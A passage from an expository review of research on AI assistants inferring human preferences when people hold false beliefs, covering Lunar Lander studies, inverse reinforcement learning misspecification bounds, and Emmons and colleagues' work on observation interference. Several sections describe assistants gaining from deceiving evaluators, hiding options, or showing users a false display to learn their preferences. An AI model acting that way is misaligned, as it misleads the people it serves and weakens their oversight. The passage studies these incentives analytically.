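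In another simulation, a person with false beliefs moved around a grid, and Reddy and colleagues compared three ways to infer the person's rewards. A standard method that assumed correct beliefs failed. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance, but much worse than a method that first learned the beliefs from tasks with known rewards. Reddy and colleagues connect this result to the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

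They then tried the method with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The program searched for physics settings under which their play would have made sense, and the settings it found made the game slower. After that, whenever a player fired a thruster, the program worked out where this would have taken the craft in the slower game and chose the action that would bring it closest to that point in the real one.

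With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "my actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Players also switched actions more often, performing 84 a minute instead of 18, which helped them keep the craft steady.

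The study shows that a learned model of someone's beliefs can be useful, but it doesn't establish that the players held those beliefs. Reddy and colleagues mention that people may understand the real physics but plan with a simplified version because the full one takes too much effort. The craft also moved 30% more slowly with assistance, and a slower craft might be easier to land whatever the players believed. The assistant could learn the players' beliefs without inferring their preferences, because the game's designers had set the goal. The belief models were also small, with at most seven adjustable numbers in the continuous tasks.

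### Assuming that the person is mostly right

When the goal isn't known, an assistant can instead assume that the person's beliefs are probably accurate. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate an expert's reward function and beliefs about the environment together from recorded behaviour. They look for the pair that maximises the average, over the recorded steps, of

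log π̂(a | s) + λ · log P̂(s′ | s, a)

The first term is larger when the expert's actions make sense given the estimated rewards and beliefs. The second is larger when the estimated beliefs would have predicted what happened next. The number λ represents how accurate the assistant thinks the expert's beliefs are.

Without the second term, the method can explain any choice by making either its reward higher or its imagined results better. Wei and colleagues say that their prior reduces this ambiguity "to some extent". They show the effect on a grid of 25 squares, using 100 recorded trips by an expert heading for the top right corner. With λ at 0.001, the estimated beliefs included many impossible diagonal moves, which tended to point towards the goal, and the estimated rewards were high even in squares far from it. With λ at 0.5 or 10, the estimated beliefs included fewer impossible moves,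 and the high rewards were closer to the corner.

A large λ also makes the learned policy more robust. The recordings show what happens when the expert acts, but leave the results of other actions uncertain. The method assumes that unfamiliar situations will be bad for the learner, which gives it less reason to risk them. Wei and colleagues tested two versions of the method on simulated walking and running robots, with ten expert recordings per task. Their methods did better than earlier ones in six of nine settings.

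The experts in these tests knew what they were doing, so the results give little evidence about people with false beliefs. The assumption behind a large λ can do harm when someone is badly mistaken. Suppose an assistant has seen the tank drain each time the left switch is pressed, and a user asks for left. A large λ makes the assistant more likely to conclude that the user knows this and wants an empty tank. A small λ allows for a confused user but gives the assistant little reason to prefer one explanation to the other. Wei and colleagues suggest that future work look for better priors for biased people.

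### Beliefs about what the assistant has done

People also judge an assistant's work, and they can be wrong about what they are judging. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Training on such mistaken approval can reward deception, but an assistant that knows what the evaluators believed can still learn from it what they want. If they approved because they thought the hand had grasped the ball, their approval shows that they like grasping. Lang and Forré (2025) turn this idea into a mathematical theory in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*.

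They assume that a person judges behaviour by a list of features, such as whether a program works. Let fᵢ be how much of feature i the behaviour really has, bᵢ how much the person believes it has, and rᵢ how much the person values that feature. Then

real value = Σ fᵢrᵢ

rating = Σ bᵢrᵢ

A human belief model specifies the features, their real amounts, the amounts the person believes there are, and any restrictions on what the person might value. The assistant knows this model and the ratings, and has to work out what the person actually values.

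The following example reduces one of Lang and Forré's examples to two features and uses made-up ratings. A user rates three programs and cares whether each one works and whether it has a security flaw.

| Program | Real features (works, flawed) | Believed features | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 3 |
| B | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | −2 |

Suppose the assistant has ratings only for A and B. If it assumes that the user noticed the flaw in B, it concludes that the user doesn't mind flaws, because B got the same rating as A. If it knows what the user believed, it learns from both ratings that working is worth 3 but nothing about flaws. A flaw could have any value t, so B could be worth 3 + t. Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity, which consists of all the changes in real values that would leave every rating the same.

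The rating for C removes it. The user believed that C works and has a flaw, so 3 + t = −2 and a flaw is worth −5. The assistant can now infer that B is really worth −2, although the user rated it 3. An assistant that assumed the user saw everything would have two different ratings for what it took to be the same features. If it averaged them, it would value a flaw at −2.5, half the right amount.

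C would be just as informative if it had no flaw and the user only imagined one, since the rating depends on what the user believes. Enough variation in the user's beliefs can remove the ambiguity, and Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if none remains. Completeness is guaranteed if adding and subtracting multiples of the believed feature lists can produce every list that the real behaviour could have. Multiples of (1, 0) never produce (1, 1), so A and B are not enough. Prior knowledge about the person's values can also remove the ambiguity. If the assistant knew that a flaw is exactly as bad for this user as working is good, it could infer −3 from the rating for A alone, though this would be wrong for the user in the table.

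An assistant will rarely know a person's exact features and beliefs. Lang and Forré show that it can use a substitute model if that model covers the true one. A substitute covers the true model if, for any values the person might have, some choice of values in the substitute produces the same real values and the same ratings. If the substitute is also complete, the assistant's conclusions are correct.

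Suppose the assistant treats password leaks and code injection as separate flaws, while the user lumps them together. The assistant's model covers the user's, because it can give both flaws the same value, but the assistant needs more evidence. If program C contained a password leak, its rating doesn't determine the value of code injection, so the assistant needs a fourth program that the user believes has an injection flaw. In general, a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one.

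Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from the internal features of large AI models, which may be rich enough to represent the concepts people use. They haven't tested this, and their theory assumes that ratings are exact sums of feature values. It also needs a good account of what the person believed on each occasion, which ratings alone don't provide.

### Evidence that separates the two

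If the observer could set both umbrella carriers' beliefs, one more choice would be enough to tell the two apart. Suppose both read and believe a forecast of a 10% chance of rain. The first still carries the umbrella, although carrying it lowers their payoff by 3, and the second leaves it at home. An assistant can do something similar by giving a person information, checking that they accept it, and seeing what they choose.

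A controlled task gives the user a known goal, so the assistant can infer the user's beliefs from the response. For example, an assistant could ask the tank user how to fill the tank. If the user wrongly says "press left", the assistant learns that the user has confused the switches and can interpret a later order accordingly. The test works only if the user tries to do what the assistant asks and still has the same belief when the real order comes. It also has to cover the relevant belief, because someone who confuses the switches on this tank may understand every other tank.

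Asking a direct question such as "should the tank be full?" is quicker, but the answer is also behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, a user who says yes could want an empty tank and be answering perversely. We can rule this out by assuming that people usually answer simple questions sincerely, which few would dispute. The assumption is less reliable when people find a question hard or embarrassing, or misunderstand it.

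*What does an imperfect agent want?* (Armstrong, 2016) compares several ways to establish people's preferences. An assistant could assume that people know their own reward function. It would then at least start out trying to discover that function, but Armstrong objects that people don't have this knowledge. The assistant could instead treat people's answers as the definition of what they want. Those answers do exist, but the assistant would have an incentive to influence them. It could also look for the values that best fit people's behaviour. Armstrong thought the most promising approach was to model people's irrationality in detail and tell the assistant which parts of their behaviour to ignore or correct. The more accurate this model is, the better the other approaches work.

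An assistant can combine these kinds of evidence and use one to check another, because their assumptions are different enough. If a user fails the test for the switches, says that the tank should be full, and changes the order when told what left does, every sensible explanation involves the same mistake. A perverse user could have done the same, but an assistant has no more reason to take that possibility seriously than a human helper would.

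### When the preference depends on the mistake

All of these methods assume that the person has a preference that would still make sense without the false belief. The man who mistook petrol for gin has such a preference, because gin exists and another bottle may contain some. But suppose a woman asks a household robot to put out a meal every evening for her grandmother's ghost. She values the meal only as a way to keep her grandmother from going hungry, and nothing the robot could do would affect that.

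John Wentworth described the general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People's values depend on variables in their own models of the world, and these may not correspond to anything in the world itself or in an AI's model of it. If the woman's utility is U(g), where g is how well fed the ghost is, the robot has no g to put into the formula, so it can know her utility function perfectly and still not know which real outcomes she would prefer.

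A human belief model gives an answer here, but only because someone has to specify the real features in advance. The feature "the ghost has eaten" is always absent in reality, so it adds nothing to the real value of any outcome. If nothing else about the meals matters to the woman, the model is complete and implies that they are worthless to her. She might agree, but she might equally want to keep the custom as a way to remember her grandmother, or give the food to a neighbour who needs it. Her behaviour so far fits all of these preferences, since she has never had to choose between them.

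Other cases are easier. An eighteenth-century patient who wanted a doctor to balance his humours, the bodily fluids then thought to determine health, presumably also wanted to feel better. That purpose doesn't depend on the false theory, so a modern doctor could recognise and pursue it. In the ghost case, it is unclear whether such a separate purpose exists or what it would be.

The robot could tell the woman that there is no ghost and ask what she would like to do with the meals. If she believes the robot, she may have to form a new preference rather than report an old one. Her decision could depend on how the robot tells her, whether she is grieving and which alternatives it mentions first.

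## How much does a wrong model of the person cost?

An assistant doesn't always need an accurate model of a person to make the right choice. In the tank example, where 80 of 85 users want the tank full and one in five confuses the switches, an assistant that hears "press left" and can't ask should press right. Suppose it doesn't know how many users confuse the switches and uses an estimate, q. It then puts the probability that the user wants a full tank at

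80q / (80q + 5(1 − q))

This is above 1/2 whenever q is above 1/17, or about 5.9%. An assistant presses right whether it thinks 6% or 60% of users are confused, but if it thinks 5% are, it presses left and loses 6 on average. If the assistant can ask the right question at a penalty of 1, it will ask whenever its estimate is between about 0.3% and 54%, and the user will end up with 9.

The case for inferring preferences depends on how often realistic errors in the assistant's model of the person change what the assistant does. If these changes often lead to terrible results, worst-case policies and obedience become more attractive. The main results on this question are from 2018 to 2023 and come from theorems, small simulated tasks and experiments with 60 people or fewer.

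### A tiny error that reverses the answer

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for a general relationship between errors in the human model and errors in the inferred reward. They measured the first with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π* is how the person really behaves and π̃ is how the assistant thinks they behave, the divergence in a given state is

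D(π* ‖ π̃) = Σ_a π*(a) · log(π*(a) / π̃(a))

This measure of error is 0 if the assistant's model of the person matches how the person actually behaves, and infinite if the person sometimes does something the assistant thinks impossible. An assistant that assumes everyone knows the tank's switches has an infinite error by this measure.

Hong and colleagues prove that when actions can vary continuously, even a very small error in the human model can make the assistant badly wrong about a person's reward parameters. For any human model, any set of observed actions and any tolerance above zero, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the model in every state, and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones, but whose reward parameters the assistant infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

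Their example involves a single choice, which we can picture as setting a dial between 0 and 1. A setting of a is worth a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ), so a person with θ near 1 likes high settings and a person with θ near 0 likes low ones. The assistant assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational. The real person is too, except that if her θ is below 0.001, she gives a minuscule interval near the top of the dial a billion times the weight the assistant expects. When the assistant sees her pick a setting in that interval, it concludes that θ is close to 1 and will turn the dial up, although she wants it down.

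If the interval covers a trillionth of the dial, she will pick a setting inside it only about once in 1,700 tries. The rest of her behaviour matches the model almost perfectly, so the divergence is very small. But the assistant goes wrong only if it sees nothing except that rare choice. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because they had to make the person depart from the model at exactly the actions the assistant observed.

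### What keeps the error in proportion

They also prove a more encouraging result. Suppose the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Then the inferred parameters θ̃ and the true ones θ* satisfy

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E_s[D(π* ‖ π̃)]

where the average on the right is over the states the person visits. With plenty of data, the assistant picks the θ̃ whose predictions diverge least from the person's behaviour. Because of the curvature, parameters at a distance d from θ̃ must diverge by at least cd²/2 more. The true parameters diverge by only D, so cd²/2 can't exceed D, and d² can't exceed 2D/c.

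The curvature condition rules out an action that becomes less attractive as a reward rises and then becomes attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate has improved. But the condition can fail in settings as simple as a grid of nine squares described by Hong and colleagues, in which moving up is best when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound where the condition fails could get a catastrophically wrong answer without noticing.

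The bound applies directly to false beliefs. Let Δ_P be the largest difference between the transition probabilities the person believes in and those the assistant attributes to them. Then the average divergence is at most

2|A| · R_max · Δ_P / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. A better model of the person's beliefs therefore gives a tighter limit on the error. The limit itself can be very loose, though. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.98, it is 25,000 times Δ_P.

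In some environments, a small error in the reward can also lead to a large loss. Hong and colleagues chose not to measure the assistant's performance for this reason. They could not put a limit on the loss without knowing the environment in which the assistant would act.

### Which errors leave the best policy unchanged?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply a stricter standard by asking which wrong human models still lead to exactly the right conclusion, given unlimited data. They consider two definitions of success. The inferred reward must have the same optimal policies as the true one or, more demandingly, rank all policies in the same order.

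They study three common models. The first assumes that people always act optimally, and the second that they are Boltzmann-rational. The third, maximum causal entropy, describes someone who pursues reward while keeping their actions as random as possible.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None; even a correct model can't recover the ranking |
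| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong error rate only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

The Boltzmann model's wide tolerance doesn't cover most mistaken requests, because the person's most frequent action must be the best one. Someone who hesitates or slips can meet this condition, but someone who confuses two switches will usually press the wrong one.

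None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. For example, suppose a user thinks a button on a drinks machine gives tea or coffee with equal probability. They press it rather than take a glass of water, which they value at 4. They might value tea at 10 and coffee at 0, or the reverse, since the button would seem to be worth 5 either way. In fact, it gives tea nine times out of ten, so it is worth 9 to a tea drinker and 1 to a coffee drinker. An assistant that thinks the user knows the real odds will rule out the possibility that they prefer coffee and press the button, even though a coffee drinker would be better off with water.

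Skalse and Abate show that this problem affects almost any natural human model if rewards can take any form. It may disappear if the assistant knows in advance that only certain kinds of reward are possible. Their standard also counts trivial errors as failures. They expect nearly correct transition probabilities to lead to nearly correct policies, but leave this for later work. The bound from Hong and colleagues gives this some support, at least for the reward parameters and where the curvature condition holds.

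### Simulated mistakes and ten pilots

Hong and colleagues tested their bound on three small grids. A simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1, and had to avoid lava on the way. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The assistant knew everything except the value of the goal, and assumed the person understood the risks and planned sensibly.

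Some of the simulated people underestimated the chance of going astray and took the dangerous route to the goal too readily, which would make the goal look more valuable than it was. Others were short-sighted and settled for the nearer square. In both cases, the error in the inferred value grew with the divergence between the model and the person, but less than proportionally.

The results were similar in Lunar Lander, the game Reddy and colleagues had used. The assistant had to infer where the landing pad was. The simulated pilots either had false beliefs about their thrusters or hadn't finished learning to fly.

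To test with real behaviour, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing the game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The assistant modelled the human as a mixture of a near-perfect pilot and the imitator. As the imitator's share increased, the error in the inferred position fell, and a small error in the model never produced a very bad estimate.

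These results suggest that work on human models is worthwhile, but the tests favoured that conclusion. Each had only one unknown number, and the true value was always among the possibilities the assistant considered. Milli and colleagues found in their obedience study that a robot could do worse than a blindly obedient one if it failed to consider something the person cared about. The mixtures in the Lunar Lander test also moved straight towards the right answer. A designer who corrects one bias and overlooks another may not make such steady progress.

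### Does the person know that the assistant is learning?

Someone who doesn't realise a robot is learning from them has no reason to make their actions informative. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this matters in a simulated kitchen.

A person and a robot cook one of four recipes from three ingredients, and only the person knows which recipe they are making. At each step, each can add an ingredient or wait. In the cooperative solution, the person uses these choices to show the robot which recipe she wants. For instance, if the options are soup and a sandwich, she adds tomatoes first if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Someone who acts as if alone might start with bread or meat, which both recipes need. The table shows the proportion of attempts that produced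 the right dish.

| Person's behaviour | Robot expects teaching | Robot expects teaching with errors | Robot expects solo behaviour | Robot expects solo behaviour with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Teaches, with errors | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Acts as if alone | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Acts as if alone, with errors | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

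Success falls steeply when the person stops teaching, and this change in behaviour matters more than the robot's wrong model of it. When the person acts as if alone, they and the robot succeed only 70% of the time, even if the robot correctly expects this. When the person teaches, they succeed every time, even if the robot expects error-free solo behaviour. Average success ranges from 41% to 94% across the four kinds of person, but only from 66% to 77% across the four robots. In this task, telling people that the robot is learning would help more than improving the robot's model of them.

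Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot with 12 people, most of whom had technical backgrounds. They told each participant which of two virtual robots was programmed to assume that people would teach it. That robot succeeded significantly more often than the other when there were five possible recipes, but there was no significant difference with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the robot that assumed teaching.

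### Literal and pedagogic readings

A robot that expects people to teach it draws stronger conclusions from what they do. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether a robot can safely assume that a person is teaching when it doesn't know. In their example, a robot watches someone walk along a pavement and has to decide whether it may cross the grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal person, who only wants to reach the destination, is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

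Suppose a robot starts with no opinion about whether the grass is forbidden, then sees someone walking on the pavement. If it interprets the walker literally, it raises its probability that the grass is forbidden from 1/2 to 2/3. If it assumes the walker is teaching, it becomes certain. When the walker was just going somewhere, that certainty is far more than one walk justifies.

Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and pedagogic person, and R₀ and R₁ the robots that respond best to each. U is the payoff they share. Milli and Dragan prove that

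U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, and the last because R₀ is the best response to H₀. The middle one holds on the assumption that teaching a literal robot works at least as well as ignoring it. So a literal robot with a pedagogic person never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

This supports literal robots less than it first appears to, because the comparison changes the person as well as the robot. For example, payoffs of 100, 60, 50 and 45 satisfy all three inequalities, but with these payoffs, reading a teacher literally loses 40, while reading a literal person as a teacher loses only 5. A designer would then prefer the pedagogic robot unless more than eight out of nine people were literal.

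The human data are stronger evidence. Milli and Dragan used an earlier experiment in which 60 online participants moved around a coloured grid. Each of three colours was either safe or subtracted 2 points, which gave a robot eight possible reward functions to choose between. In half the design, participants were asked only to score well. In the other half, they were told that a learner would see their route and that they would earn a bonus based on the learner's score. The literal robot was more accurate with both groups, although its lead with participants who were trying to teach was not statistically significant.

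One explanation is that people who try to teach don't do it consistently. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people in the literal group, but the pedagogic model better described only 70% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal one, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

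Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's actions better didn't improve its guesses. Milli and Dragan use a small numerical example to show how this can happen, illustrated here with a story. Of nine visitors to a kitchen, three want tea and six want coffee. Two of the tea drinkers reach for the teapot and one for the kettle. Two of the coffee drinkers reach for the kettle and four for the grinder.

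An assistant wrongly assumes that equal numbers of visitors want tea and coffee. One model of the visitors correctly predicts that a third of coffee drinkers reach for the kettle, while another predicts two-thirds. Both are right about tea drinkers. When someone reaches for the kettle, an assistant using the first model concludes that tea and coffee are equally likely. With the second model, it gives coffee a probability of 2/3, which is correct because two of the three people who reached for the kettle wanted coffee. The second model leads to the right answer despite being less accurate, because its error offsets the assistant's wrong assumption about how many people want coffee.

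Predictive accuracy is therefore an incomplete test of a human model. The AssistanceZero paper also measures how fast its human models build houses, but building speed doesn't measure how well a model reveals what someone wants.

The two studies got different results with people, perhaps because the kitchen participants knew which robot expected teaching and had only two moves to plan. Participants in the grid experiment were teaching an imagined human learner. Neither study included people with false beliefs about the task itself.

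### People who are still finding out what they like

A person can also be wrong about their own preferences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models someone who has to learn their preferences by experience. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Here the person requests an option, the robot chooses that option or a different one, and the person finds out how good the chosen option was. The robot sees the requests but not the payoffs.

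If people already know what they like and make only random errors, the robot can choose whatever they request most often and will make only a limited number of mistakes, however long the game lasts. The same rule can fail permanently with a person who is still learning. Suppose someone's usual tea is worth 0.5 to them, and a new tea has an 80% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0. They try the new tea once, get a bad cup and go back to the usual one. The robot takes their repeated requests as evidence of an informed preference and keeps serving the usual tea, which loses them an average of 0.3 per cup.

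Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid this by occasionally choosing each option itself, at ever longer intervals, so that the person gets enough experience to judge the options. Between these trials, the robot chooses whatever the person requests most often. This works if the person requests the option with the best record so far more often than any other.

They also trained robots to help six kinds of simulated person over 50 rounds with four options, each of which gave a reward of 1 or 0. A player who knew each option's average reward could expect to score 40. The table shows how much each robot changed the person's score. The "simple learner" chooses at random a tenth of the time and otherwise picks the option with the best average so far.

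| Simulated person | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the person already knows | Robot assumes a simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learner | 2.13 | −3.95 | 2.13 |
| Repeats an option after a win, switches after a loss | 3.75 | −1.97 | 0.94 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best (Thompson sampling) | 0.60 | −0.19 | 0.33 |
| Favours good or uncertain options, with some noise | 2.43 | 1.28 | 1.76 |
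| Near-optimal learner (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |
| Already knows, with random errors | 1.46 | 1.46 | 0.24 |

For four of the five learners, a robot that ignored their learning was worse than no robot. Even with the right model, the robot slightly hindered the near-optimal learner, because the training method found only approximate solutions. A robot that accounted for learning could also do harm if it assumed the wrong kind of learner. One trained to help someone who uses Thompson sampling lowered the simple learner's score by 2.18.

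An obedient robot, which always chooses what the person requests, would leave these scores unchanged. Each of the six trained robots made at least one kind of person worse off, so a maximin designer choosing only among them and the obedient robot would choose the obedient one. A designer who thought all six kinds of person equally likely would choose the robot that assumes a simple learner, which raises scores by about 0.7 on average. The tests used only simulated people, so they don't measure how common each kind is in reality.

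A person who repeats an option after a win and switches after a loss is a poor learner who keeps abandoning the best option after bad luck. But a robot that knows about this habit can infer from each choice whether the previous round was a win or a loss, so it can do as well as if it saw the payoffs itself. In the simulations, this person and the robot together fell 3.5 points short of the ideal score, compared with 3.2 for the near-optimal learner alone. Across 12 versions of the learners, those whose first five requests revealed more about the best option generally did better with help.

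Hong and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Chan, Critch and Dragan, *Human irrationality*, which found that knowing how a person is irrational can make reward inference more accurate than it would be with an optimal person. A perfectly rational person always picks the better of two options, whether it is better by 1 or by 3. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 makes random errors, picking the better option 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 95% when it is 3, so their error rate shows how strong the preference is. This helps only if the model of the errors is right. For example, the robot that assumed people already knew what they liked lowered the win-and-repeat learner's score by about 2.

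### Options the person never noticed

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) considers robots that are wrong about which options a person was choosing between. A shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed a cheaper, larger bag in dull packaging. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

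Suppose a person picks c, the best of the options she considered, and the robot has a list of the options it thinks she considered. If the list leaves out some of her options but adds none, c is at least as good to her as everything on it, so every comparison the robot makes is true. At worst, the list contains only c and the robot learns nothing. If the list includes options she overlooked, she might have preferred one of them, d, to c. The robot then wrongly concludes that c is at least as good to her as d, and may rule out her real preferences.

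Freedman and colleagues nevertheless suggest erring towards a long list. They simulated people who demonstrated routes across four grids containing lava, and the robot modelled these people as Boltzmann-rational. In the table, regret is how much worse the robot did than it would have done with the correct list, so a negative number means the wrong list helped.

| Robot's list of options | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
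|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some wrongly included | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some wrongly included | No | 2.06 |

The first two figures mirror each other because swapping the person's list with the one the robot assumes reverses the effect of the error. Suppose a person would make the same choice from either of two lists, and the robot would do better by reasoning from the first. The robot loses if the person chose from the first list and it assumes the second, and gains the same amount if the lists are swapped. When both arrangements are equally likely, the average regret is 0. Real errors may be less balanced, since a robot that knows everything on a shop's shelves will probably overestimate how much shoppers notice.

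With 24 trials of each kind, the difference between 0.04 and −0.04 is far too small to be evidence in favour of long lists. Freedman and colleagues also report that short lists tended to make the robot overconfident. This is puzzling, because a robot with only one option on its list learns nothing and should be less confident than it could be.

The last row gives a better reason for their advice. The median regret was 0 even there, but a few cases of high regret raised the average, and the highest was 24.7. In the most harmful cases, the person had only bad routes to choose from, and the least bad one, which she picked, was the worst on the robot's list. The robot concluded that she wanted a long walk through lava. A longer list would probably have included an even worse route that she had rejected.

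The argument for a short list assumes that the person considered everything on it. A robot that shortens its list without knowing what she noticed may remove the bad options she rejected and keep the good ones she never saw, which leads to the situation in the last row. It should rely on a short list only when it has evidence of what she considered, such as having seen her compare two bags.

Freedman and colleagues also tried a more realistic mistake. Their simulated person thought every route had to finish at a square marked as the goal, so she never considered routes that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. The robot assumed she had rejected those routes, and its regret was 0.67. The researchers suggest that robots could look for choices that seem implausible given the assumed options, and check those options with the person. In the shop, the robot could first ask whether the shopper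 had seen the cheaper bag, and only then draw conclusions about her taste in packaging.

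## Does the assistant gain from leaving the person misinformed?

A robot that asks a shopper whether she noticed the cheaper bag of peanuts also tells her that it exists. This should usually help an assistant that serves her actual preferences, because it shares her payoff and gains when she chooses better. Correcting the driver who overestimates the danger of the fast lane should help in the same way. An AI that plans around the driver's fear uses the middle lane, worth 8, but if the driver knew the real risks, it could use the fast lane, worth 10.

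Whatever policy the assistant follows, a rational person who knows everything relevant picks the response that is actually best for them, so a false belief can't lead them to a better one. The assistant gains nothing by leaving the person with a false belief if it could correct that belief without sacrificing anything else and the person would then have no other errors.

That last condition matters. Suppose a cook remembers a recipe as 200 degrees when it is 180, and also wrongly thinks her oven runs 20 degrees hotter than its dial shows, so she sets the dial to 180, which is the correct temperature. If an assistant tells her only that the dial is accurate, she will turn it up to 200 and burn the cake. If the assistant can't also mention the recipe, it does better to say nothing about the oven.

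### Three reasons to limit what the person sees

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) found in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an assistant may also gain by restricting the information of someone who has made no mistake. Their games extend CIRL to settings where each player may see only part of the state of the world. Each gets their own observations, and either player's actions can affect what the other observes.

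An action is observation interference if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the person more information. One observation is more informative than another if the person could produce the second from the first, for instance by deleting part of it, but couldn't do the reverse.

An assistant often has no reason to interfere with what the person observes. In one example, it installs CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics processors, on a machine that keeps no logs. The installation works half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant first turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and gets 0.5 on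 average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though this reveals its own failures. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the person's observations already determine everything the assistant sees, some optimal pair of policies for the person and the assistant involves no interference.

An assistant that has private information may interfere with what the user sees to convey it. Suppose a user asks her computer which of ten versions of CUDA are available. Six are, but only two of them work with her other software, and only the assistant knows which two. If she sees all six and picks at random, she succeeds a third of the time. If the assistant deletes the four incompatible versions from the list, she always succeeds, even if she doesn't know about the deletions and assumes the list is complete.

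The assistant doesn't need to edit the list if it can tell her which versions to choose. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant never has this reason to interfere if it can tell the person everything it has observed without penalty. They still expect the problem to matter in practice, because reading messages takes effort and people don't always understand them.

The assistant may also interfere to find out what the person wants. For example, a user chooses between two computers in a cluster, and the assistant will later choose a computer for her. She cares a great deal whether a computer is built for graphics or ordinary processing, and slightly about who made its processor. Both computers available now are the ordinary kind, so her choice would reveal only which brand she prefers. The assistant can learn which kind of computer she prefers by making one of them look like a graphics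 machine.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the right kind of computer is worth 10 to her and the right brand 1. The false display lowers her payoff by 0.5 on average today, because she can't choose by brand, but raises it by 5 later, because the assistant doesn't have to guess. If answering a question reduced her payoff by less than 0.5, asking would be better still. Emmons and colleagues prove that free communication in both directions removes both this incentive and the previous one, but they note that an assistant with many decisions to make can't ask about each one.

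In theory, the user could instead use her choice as a code, picking the first computer if she prefers graphics machines and the second if she doesn't. The assistant would then not need to interfere. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, because she and the assistant would have to agree on the code beforehand and she would have to ignore which computer she wants today.

The third reason is human error. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can give her the full manual, which lists the exact values, or a summary that shows only which setting is better. The user is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, where a larger β now means fewer mistakes.

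With the manual, she picks the wrong setting 27% of the time when the right one is worth 1, and almost never when it is worth 7. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4 and picks the wrong one 1.8% of the time. On average, she gets 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary.

The summary helps because it hides from the user that little is sometimes at stake, so the user stays careful. The calculation doesn't depend on the manual's length, although Emmons and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to misread a long one. A user who never made mistakes would get 4 with either document, so the assistant would have no incentive to withhold information. Adding a message channel would not obviously fix this, since the user can already learn from either document which setting to choose.

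The advantage also depends on how error-prone she is. At β = 0.1, the manual is worth more than the summary (2.60 versus 2.39). She makes frequent mistakes even when 7 is at stake, and knowing the stakes helps her avoid some of them. An assistant with the wrong estimate of β could therefore withhold information that the user needs.

In a simulation, a person chose one of five products. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers, one visible to the person and one that the assistant could sometimes see. The assistant could hide products but not send messages. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which left it to make the choice. As the person became more rational, hiding products lost more useful information. When the person was reasonably rational, an assistant with no private information did worse with each product it hid.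 Having more private information gave the assistant more reason to hide some products.

### Why free information can still seem to hurt

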